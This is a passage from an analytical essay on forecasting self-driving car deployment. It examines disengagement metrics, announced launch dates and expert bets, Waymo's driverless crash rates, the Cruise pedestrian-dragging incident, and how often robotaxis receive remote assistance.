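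Companies also decided for themselves what to report. The legal test was whether safety required the driver to take over, which often becomes clear only when engineers replay the event in simulation. If the replay shows that the car would have continued safely, one company might report the event and another might leave it out, as The Robot Report noted in 2024. Apple, for example, listed every kind of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, for the first half of the 2018 reporting year, then counted only the important ones. Its rate went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. A large part of this hundredfold gain, which would normally represent two nines of progress, probably came from the new definition. Apple also drove far fewer miles in 2019.

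Disengagement rates also depended on the safety driver. Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so a cautious driver produces a worse rate than a relaxed one in the same car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that rates may fall because drivers come to trust a vehicle. Drivers may also become less attentive. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers reacted more slowly as cumulative miles increased, though the correlation was weak, at 0.19 for Waymo. But drivers don't always intervene less with experience. A survey described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that disengagements initiated by the driver stayed frequent while those initiated by the car declined. A forecaster who sees only the total cannot tell whether a change came from the software or the driver.

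Because the scores were public, companies had a reason to influence them. Aurora's Urmson described a driver under pressure to keep the score up who hesitates to switch on autonomous mode before a difficult stretch. Driving that stretch by hand produces no disengagement and keeps those miles out of the record. Aurora logged 39,729 test miles on public roads in 2019 and drove 13,429 of them autonomously. It had moved most of its testing into simulation, which California did not count.

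### Why California dropped the measure

The DMV had never endorsed the league tables. A spokesman said in early 2020 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology's capabilities, because permit holders tested in different ways, places and conditions. On April 28, 2026, the state approved new rules that ended disengagement reporting. The DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, although the text of the rule was narrower.

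Instead of disengagements, companies must report system failures, meaning malfunctions that keep the software from driving reliably and cause the test driver to take over. They must also report the distance their vehicles drive in testing and deployment, cases where a driverless vehicle gets stuck, and hard braking. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), at roughly half the acceleration of gravity or more, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The rules also expand crash reporting and let police issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws.

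The new measures remove some of the old distortions. Hard braking does not depend on how nervous the safety driver is, and the record no longer stops when a company starts carrying passengers. But the new measures may miss some driving errors. Industry commenters had asked for the system-failure count as a replacement, to avoid reporting routine takeovers. As the DMV describes it, a takeover counts only if it follows a malfunction or degradation of the system. If every component is working and the car misjudges a cyclist, a smooth takeover by the driver may not appear in the data. The old series also cannot be continued, because a count of system failures in 2027 will not be comparable with a disengagement rate from 2020.

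California now bases permits on a safety case and a minimum amount of driving. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, a car that drove 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that it fails less often than about once every 17,000 miles.

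## Announced dates, bets and expert forecasts

Aurora missed its announced launch date by only four months, but many other companies have done much worse. Industry experts have repeatedly had to push back their predicted dates, while two outsiders who published their reasoning made better forecasts.

### Dates that companies announced

Ford made one of the most specific promises. In an August 2016 press release, reproduced by Electrek (2016), it announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. Korosec (2016), in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, reported that the company planned to do this by expanding its Silicon Valley laboratory and investing in or buying start-ups. Those plans were about staff and money, which don't measure how well a car drives. BMW and Volvo also planned driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian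 Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

General Motors promised autonomous vehicles by 1960 at the 1939 World's Fair and promised them again at the 1964 fair, according to a list from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama* that appears in Brooks (2022), *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*.

In the table, a deadline given only as a year means the end of that year, and ongoing delays are measured to early December 2026. Tesla's promises are public statements by Elon Musk.

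| Company and date of promise | Promise | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1939 | Autonomous vehicles | 1960 | Its subsidiary Cruise gave a first driverless ride in autumn 2021 | About 61 years |
| Tesla, October 2014 | A car in which you can sleep until you arrive | 2023 | First driverless taxi rides in January 2026 | 2 years |
| Tesla, October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy | About October 2018 | As above | 7 years |
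| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing | 2021 | Its partner Argo AI shut down in October 2022 | Never launched |
| BMW and Volvo, 2016 | Driverless cars | 2021 | Neither has released one | 5 years so far |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | About 2,000 registered in Texas in early December 2026 | 6 years so far |
| Tesla, January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened that month with safety monitors; a few cars ran without them from January 2026 | 7 months |
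| Tesla, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Eight metropolitan areas in November 2026 | 11 months so far |
| Waymo, by January 2025 | Service in two more cities | 2025 | Opened in Austin and Atlanta | On time |
| Waymo, November 2025 | Riders in five more cities | 2026 | Opened in all five by February 24, 2026 | On time |

Both of Waymo's promises were for small steps in the near future. When it named the five cities, it was starting driverless operation in Miami that day and expected to start in the other four within weeks, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Waymo had already done this elsewhere, while Ford was promising, five years ahead, something no company had yet done. Waymo may still miss a more ambitious target. In February 2026 it was aiming for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year, but in October it reported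 just over 500,000.

Tesla's Austin launch came close to what Musk had promised. The service opened on time, but it was supervised, and he had promised an unsupervised one.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk has made far more dated forecasts about self-driving than any other executive. In October 2014 he said full autonomy was about nine years away. A year later his estimate was three years, and two months after that it was two. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" that was less than two years from completion, though he expected regulators to take at least another year. Every year from 2018 to 2025, he predicted that some form of full self-driving would arrive that year or the next.

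If Tesla's first driverless taxi rides, in January 2026, count as the outcome, the 2014 forecast was two years too early. That is closer than any forecast of full autonomy Musk made in the following eight years. His forecasts got worse even as Tesla collected a great deal of driving data. The repeated forecast of "next year" was also useless for estimating the lead time, since the actual wait was more than seven years from November 2018 and one year from January 2025.

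In May 2017 Musk said that a car that works 99.9 percent of the time is not good enough, because nobody would fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. In the same talk, he predicted that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He knew that Tesla had to make failures much rarer, but he badly underestimated how long that would take.

Musk did better with single events a few weeks or months away. In June 2025 he predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the end of the month, and a Model Y made the 15-mile trip with nobody on board. In January 2026 he said that Cybercab production would start in April. It started that month, but very slowly.

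### Christiano's ten-city bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He repeated the bet about a dozen times because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed. He argued mainly that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limitations.

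Christiano put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, at 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017, and below 50 percent by 2018. He conceded the bets in July 2023. Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified, though a reader of his retrospective listed eight where Cruise was operating or might soon operate. In hindsight, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 percent, and he considered 10 percent about as unreasonable as 60.

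The outcome can't settle that last point. If one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, and it doesn't happen, the outcome favors the second forecaster by 0.9 to 0.4, or a little over two to one. A reader who had trusted both equally should now place about 69 percent of that trust in the second. Losing a dozen bets adds no further evidence, because they all concerned the same event.

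Christiano's next forecast was much more accurate, off by less than two months. In July 2023 he gave a median of about two and a half years, or January 2026, for when the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. On February 24, 2026, Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, but Waymo's San Francisco Bay Area service already covered San Jose, which is, so the count is still ten.

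The margin is larger if "a member of the public" means anyone, since Waymo at first admitted only selected riders in the four new cities. It opened Dallas to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and did the same in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. By that definition, the tenth city probably qualified in the second half of 2026, up to nine months after the median.

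Some of this accuracy was luck. Christiano relied on public announcements, and three months after his forecast Cruise, which had been expanding into several cities, stopped all driverless operation. Waymo's later growth happened to make up for Cruise's withdrawal. Christiano also changed his estimate from two years to two and a half within a minute of posting it, and cited this as a sign of how unstable such numbers are. His stricter forecast, for services that could handle more than half of a city's commutes, had a median of January 2027.

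### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018. He promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than", so they are wrong only if the predicted event happens before the stated year. The next table compares his robotaxi predictions with what happened, counting services that use remote assistance.

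| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Such services in 10 major cities, over wider areas | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026 |
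| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of pickup and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |

Brooks was right about how slowly the services would spread. His ten-city date was only about a year too early, a good result for a lower limit set seven years ahead. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared the 50-city prediction correct in mid-2026, 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong.

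Brooks was far too pessimistic about what the first services would be able to do. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032, and that it came eight years early (Brooks, 2026). He did not accept that the prediction had failed, because people help the cars remotely and Waymo often won't stop exactly where he wants. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but are not what companies had promised.

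Brooks has a point that the original promises did not mention remote helpers. But he has not consistently excluded services that use them. He included these services when he scored the 50-city prediction, which made the prediction harder to satisfy but did not change the result. Including them would make the 2032 prediction wrong by eight years, and the 2021 prediction wrong by almost three months if the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city.

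Brooks based his predictions on 42 years of watching how fast research ideas, hype and large deployments each move. This is a kind of base rate, and it worked well for predicting deployment but less well for predicting the approach companies would take. He expected special freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves, both no earlier than the early 2020s. Neither has appeared, so the predictions count as correct. But Brooks asked whether he deserved any credit, since he came to think that both were technically feasible and that nobody had worked on them.

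In January 2026, Brooks said that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that a robotaxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. Three weeks later Tesla removed the monitors from its first cars, and in September it put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, into service. Also in January, Musk predicted that Tesla would be in dozens of major cities by the end of the year. In November it was operating without monitors in eight metropolitan areas, mostly in small parts of them, so Brooks had been too pessimistic and Musk too optimistic.

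### How far the experts' dates moved

The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders every two years since 2021, which makes it possible to track how their expectations changed as a group. McKinsey reported the first survey, of 75 executives, in *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* and the later results in *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and *Where to next?*.

| Expected date | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
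|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks commercially viable | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Average delay since the previous survey | – | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years |

The expected date for robotaxis appears to have stayed at 2030 between 2023 and 2025, although the 2025 article gives the earlier estimate as 2029. Either way, the experts' expected wait for robotaxis at scale hardly shortened between 2021 and 2025, going from at least five years to about five. For trucks, it grew from at least five years to seven.

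A forecaster could try to correct for this. If the robotaxi date slips by one year every two years, as it did between the last two surveys according to the 2025 article, the five-year wait shrinks by half a year annually, and robotaxis reach large scale in 2035. If the date slips by two to three years between surveys, they would never arrive. But two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the surveys give no number for "large scale". By the time of the 2025 article, companies were already giving more than 450,000 commercial rides a week in the United States and 250,000 in China.

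The executives' first forecast to come due was wrong. In 2021 they thought private cars that drive themselves on highways at Level 4 would be possible by 2024 or 2025. By 2025, nearly half of those surveyed thought the mass market would still center on systems a driver has to supervise in 2035.

The survey respondents may have been wrong about the obstacle as well as the date. In both 2021 and 2023, about 60 percent named regulation as the biggest bottleneck. The share naming technology rose from 26 to 32 percent, and by 2025 the main complaint was cost. An executive who thinks the technology is nearly ready and blames regulation will expect a launch soon after the rules change. But Texas already allowed driverless trucks, and Aurora did not launch there until 2025.

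### Were the insiders ever optimistic?

Christiano disputes the common view that people in the field were wildly optimistic. Most experts he talked to in 2016 thought ten cities by 2023 was unlikely, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought even odds were crazy. He attributes the field's reputation for optimism to vague headlines, Musk's statements and high company valuations. He points out that valuations are weak evidence of optimism because investors can pay a lot for a modest chance of a large payoff. A company worth $100 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails is worth $20 billion at a 20 percent chance of success.

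The public record contradicts part of this. Ford's announcement was specific, giving a year, a level of automation and a kind of service. In 2017 Brooks collected 23 such predictions by industry leaders from a website that tracked them. Brooks found that none of the 17 due by the end of 2021 had come true. A later version of the list has 20 predictions, and Brooks found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true either.

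Both accounts can be right, because they describe different people. An executive who announces a date is also trying to attract engineers and investors, and risks little by naming a date that proves too early, whereas an engineer asked privately for a probability has no such motive. In 2010, Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's project, expected deployment to be more than eight years away, and he was right. But people close to the technology were not always cautious. In McKinsey's 2021 survey, respondents from start-ups expected Level 4 highway driving sooner than those from traditional companies did.

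Christiano's evidence is also weaker than it sounds. It consists of his memory of conversations, only three of them with people who built the cars. The bets can't show what most people believed, since anyone who agreed with him had no reason to bet against him. He argues separately that other kinds of work may not need as much reliability as driving.

### How selection distorts the record

Collections of failed predictions exaggerate how wrong people were, even when every entry is accurate. Companies that expected to need 20 years did not publicize that estimate, so the announced dates came mostly from optimists. Musk also repeated his forecasts, so a list that counts each one separately can contain a dozen failures that all reflect one person's mistake.

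The date of the review also affects how accurate the forecasts look. Imagine 100 forecasters whose dates are spread evenly from 2018 to 2037, five in each year, and a technology that arrives at the start of 2028. Half of them named a year that was too early, so as a group they were about right. But someone who checks at the end of 2021 will find that all 20 forecasts due by then have failed. The forecasts that were too late will not be due yet.

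Skeptics can be declared right too soon for the same reason. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo kept driving. Less than six months after the column, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

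"No earlier than" predictions have the opposite bias, because a forecaster can make them safer by choosing a later year and loses nothing if the event never happens. Brooks would have scored better on San Francisco if he had also had to name a latest date, because giving an honest range would have required him to say how likely an early arrival was. Surveys avoid some of these problems because they collect a group's cautious and bold answers before anyone knows the outcome. The executives McKinsey surveyed still postponed their dates twice, so selection does not explain all of the industry's optimism.

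## Records from cars with no driver

Executives and skeptics both had to guess how cars would perform without a driver to correct them. Waymo's cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles without one, and the company publishes their mileage and crash rates. Data on how often the cars need remote help is much harder to find.

### How the miles grew

The table gives Waymo's driverless miles in millions. Teoh and colleagues compiled the company's figures through 2024. The later figures are the differences between successive totals that Waymo published.

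| Year | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.074 | – | – | – | 0.074 |
| 2021 | 0.328 | – | – | – | 0.328 |
| 2022 | 0.454 | 0.070 | – | – | 0.524 |
| 2023 | 6.52 | 2.46 | 0.14 | – | 9.12 |
| 2024 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 5.03 | 0.555 | 40.0 |
| 2025 | 40.3 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 10.2 | 120.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 23.5 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 92.0 |

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, including 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. This total leaves out newer services, such as those in Dallas and Houston.

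Early growth was a poor guide to later expansion. A forecaster who assumed each year that mileage would grow by the same factor as the year before would have predicted 0.8 million miles for 2023, and Waymo drove 11 times that. The forecast for 2024 would have been 159 million miles, four times the actual mileage, and the one for 2025 would have been about 45 percent too high. The errors shrank as the fleet grew, but mileage through 2022 did not indicate that Waymo was about to expand rapidly.

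Experience in one city was more useful for predicting progress in the next. Waymo's annual mileage in Phoenix first passed five million in the fifth calendar year of driverless rides there. Its mileage passed that mark in the third year in San Francisco, and in the second year in both Los Angeles and Austin.

Waymo and Cruise had similar driverless mileage early on, so their totals did little to distinguish them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counted about a million driverless miles that Waymo had reported to California's Public Utilities Commission and about three quarters of a million from Cruise.

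### Crashes per mile

A crash rate means little without a human benchmark, and a fair one is difficult to construct because human drivers' crashes are reported less completely. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 this included very minor contact. NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

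Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the first large comparison, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, in 2023. They found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than among human drivers, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). When the team repeated the study at 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

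The next table gives the results through June 2026. Waymo publishes the rates, and the intervals are calculated here from its rounded figures, treating the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
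| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo's figures imply only three of them, where human drivers would have had about 58. The implied count was also three at the end of 2025, so Waymo apparently drove another 100 million miles without another serious crash. The latest count may rise, though, because Waymo marks a case "unknown" until it has the police report, and counts the crash as serious only if the report confirms it.

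The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the reports of Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). This method needs no estimate of unreported crashes, but it depends on the researchers' judgment and on narratives that companies had partly redacted.

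The two approaches' results differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's crash rate there only 35 percent below the human rate, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from the type of crash counted. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, the reduction was 76 percent, though Waymo had just five such crashes. The human benchmarks also differ, at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the institute's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the institute averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

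Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. In nearly half of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody aboard who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Another limitation, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Drunk and distracted drivers also make the human average easier to beat. Teoh and colleagues caution that a rate below that average does not by itself make a service "safe."

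These objections cast more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its existence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results are consistent with a large drop in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. These findings can't be extended to other companies, because Waymo was the only one that published enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

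Cruise's safety record shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Shortly before its October 2023 accident, Cruise estimated in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, based on 5.6 million miles of observed human driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used other human data and found that Cruise crashed significantly more often than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo crashed less often. That study used the same benchmark for both companies, so its ranking of the two is more reliable than either comparison with humans. The paper appeared too late to serve as a warning, five months after California suspended Cruise's permits.

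### What 271 million miles say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its cars have now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate. But the national rate includes highways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

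The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues, who were also on city streets, were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. We could be 95 percent confident that Waymo's rate is lower if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, but not if they had been in two. Waymo's three or so serious crashes include any fatal ones, so whether we can be that confident depends on how many of those were fatal, whether pending cases add to them, and how well the human rate fits Waymo's mix of cities.

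Even a favorable result would be an average over many software releases, though about four fifths of the miles were driven in 2025 and 2026. It also would not apply to freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. In August 2026, Waymo was still preparing to test without drivers on freeways in Dallas.

### The crash that ended Cruise's service

In a crash rate, Cruise's October 2023 accident counts as one injury crash, the same as a rear-end collision that leaves someone with a sore neck. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on two investigations commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct a series of errors that the rate could not show.

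The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. As she crossed its lane, it sped up because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The software's predicted paths for her and a car in that lane were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. That car hit her and pushed her back in front of the Cruise car. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the Cruise car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

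After the car stopped, its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began pulling over with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour, and it stopped after 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The investigators found no failed hardware or software. The car could detect pedestrians, brake for obstacles and pull over after a collision, so it would have passed a checklist of those three capabilities. But it had no adequate way to handle a pedestrian it lost track of just after another car hit her. Many rare events seem implausible until they happen, and Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a person through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

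Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could not prevent the dragging, because the car was already pulling over when they connected to it, within about five seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what the assistants saw. Koopman concluded that the assistants seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while the company's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out the next morning. Cruise then failed to tell regulators promptly about the dragging, which contributed to the suspension.

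### Failures that leave no crash behind

Crash rates don't include serious mistakes in which a driverless car hits nothing, however often they happen. Waymo's cars, for example, have passed stopped school buses. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that one Waymo car passed a bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a human remote assistant.

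Driverless cars can also cause harm by standing still. In early March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a 2026 news article, points out that such delays rarely appear in the crash data companies report to the federal government.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. Hundreds of cars met dark signals that evening, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars stood in intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service. A count of failures per mile can't predict such a backlog, because it doesn't show how many cars will need help at the same time.

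California's new requirement to report stuck vehicles will capture some of these events.

### How much help the cars get

Cruise is the only robotaxi company known to have published how often its cars received remote help. In late 2023, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they received it 2 to 4 percent of the time, and the company said a remote session typically occurred every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

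For the 2022 reporting year, Cruise claimed nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement. Remote sessions were about 20,000 times as frequent as disengagements. The two figures are consistent, since many sessions were requests for advice that the car might not have needed, but the disengagement rate alone did not show how often people were involved.

Waymo has disclosed how many remote agents it has on duty, but not how often they assist its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars in the fleet, less than half as many per car as Cruise had, though not all of the cars would have been on the road at once.

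These figures limit how much help the cars can receive. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, they take about 267,000 hours to drive four million miles a week. If each agent helped one car at a time without a break, the agents could assist for at most 4.4 percent of that time. The true share is probably far lower, but the staffing figures alone do not show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

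In February 2026, Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to answer, but they were more open about how the work is done. Waymo told him that half of its remote staff work overseas and do not need a US driver's license. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that those workers are in two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

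Every company told Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice. The school bus case is evidence against relying on that. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argued that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash rates already measure the safety of that combination, which is what passengers care about, but not how safe the software would be without help. A company could cut its crash rate by improving the software or by hiring more remote assistants, so the missing assistance rate is a serious gap for anyone forecasting autonomy.

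### Tesla's undefined miles

By September 2026, Tesla had counted more than a million "unsupervised" miles. Its December total of 10 million was instead for "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised driving.

Between July and September, Tesla added roughly 15,000 miles a day. To reach 10 million by early December, it would have had to add about 100,000 a day. For a fleet of 1,300 cars, that is about 75 miles per car per day, well below the 190 or so that Waymo's cars averaged in February. So Tesla could have driven all those miles without supervision if its fleet grew quickly enough during the autumn, but it could also have reached the total by counting miles with a monitor in the car.

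The difference affects any crash rate based on the total. If only three million of the 10 million miles were driverless, dividing the driverless crashes by 10 million would give less than a third of the true rate. Counting the supervised crashes as well would not fix this, because a monitor can prevent crashes that would have happened without one. Aurora's "driverless" total has the same problem because it includes miles with an observer in the driver's seat. Waymo's "rider-only" miles are easier to use because the company defines them as miles without a human driver.

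### Too late for the first launch

Driverless miles come too late to predict a company's first launch, and they were of little use even for predicting Waymo's opening to the public in October 2020. By the end of that September, the company had driven only 65,000 miles with no one behind the wheel, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that the cars failed less than about once every 22,000 miles. Waymo must have based its decision on other, earlier evidence, some of which could in principle help a forecaster.

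One source is the simulated outcome of each takeover. The same Waymo paper covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. When the operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise and rated the severity of any collision. This corrects the main fault of California's disengagement counts, in which a harmless takeover counts the same as one that prevented a crash. The distance also exceeded the 3.9 million miles that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for learning something about injuries, but it was too short to learn about deaths.

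At least one early pattern continued. In those 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had no collisions that involved leaving the road or hitting a fixed object. Through June 2026, they had two single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have had 72. But simulations depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Waymo also published the paper only after the service had opened to the public, and no rival published a comparable record, so nobody can test whether the method ranks companies correctly.

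Serious-event rates for each operational design domain are better suited to predicting expansion. Waymo's injury crash rates in its five areas range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks vary twice as much, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A forecaster who assumed that Los Angeles would match Phoenix would have expected a rate of 0.56, about a third too low. That error is modest for a new city, but Waymo's software already worked in several others, so it is little evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be for a company entering its first city.

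Removing the driver in stages gives a more practical signal. Waymo usually carries employees without a safety driver before it admits outsiders. In Phoenix, Waymo took about 20 months to go from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to regular rides for invited passengers. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon begin driverless rides for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and by early September it had opened in three of the four. Employee rides have become a good sign that a Waymo launch is weeks or months away. They mean less for a newcomer such as Cruise, which went through the same stages in a few months and lost its permits the year after it began charging fares.

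Companies close their safety cases even later. Aurora finished its case in the month it launched, and the truck's manufacturer then asked for a person in the driver's seat anyway. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide when a release is ready, and later checks that decision against crash data. A safety case could be excellent evidence for someone who can read all of it, but an outsider who learns only that it is complete has to trust the company's judgment and gets little notice before the launch.

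### Which measures exposed the long tail

The measures differ most in how much they reveal about individually rare failures. The ranking below, from most revealing to least, is a judgment based on what companies and investigators published.

| Measure | What it revealed about rare failures | Available before the first driverless ride? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of single incidents | Specific failures missing from every list, such as Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | Only for crashes in testing |
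| Driverless crash rates by type and severity | The combined harm from all causes, known and unknown | No |
| Simulated outcomes of takeovers | Which takeovers prevented a crash, if the simulation is right | Yes, but rarely published |
| Disengagement reports | Real failures with brief explanations, mixed with harmless events | Yes |
| Remote assistance rates | How often cars wanted help, but not why | Partly |
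| Driverless mileage | How much chance rare failures had to appear | No |
| Percent-complete figures | Progress on work the company already knew about | Yes |
| Feature checklists | Only the situations someone had thought to list | Yes |

The top two places could reasonably be swapped. An investigation explains one failure in detail but doesn't show how many others remain. Crash rates include failures that nobody has identified, though without explaining them, and they come second here because they miss the incidents involving the school buses and the blocked ambulance. Disengagement reports would rank near the bottom if only the rate counted, because it is their explanations that reveal new kinds of failure.

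The last column shows a problem for forecasters. The two least revealing measures are available years before the launch, but the two most revealing mostly aren't available until after it.

Remote assistance could rank first in the table if companies published their requests sorted by cause. A request often means that the car has encountered something unfamiliar to its software, and each request adds to the record without anyone being hurt. Even at one request per 1,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would have produced about 4,000 a week in early 2026. The share of requests whose cause appeared only once would give a Good-Turing estimate of how often the cars still encounter something new.

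## Checklists, percentages and test scores for AI agents

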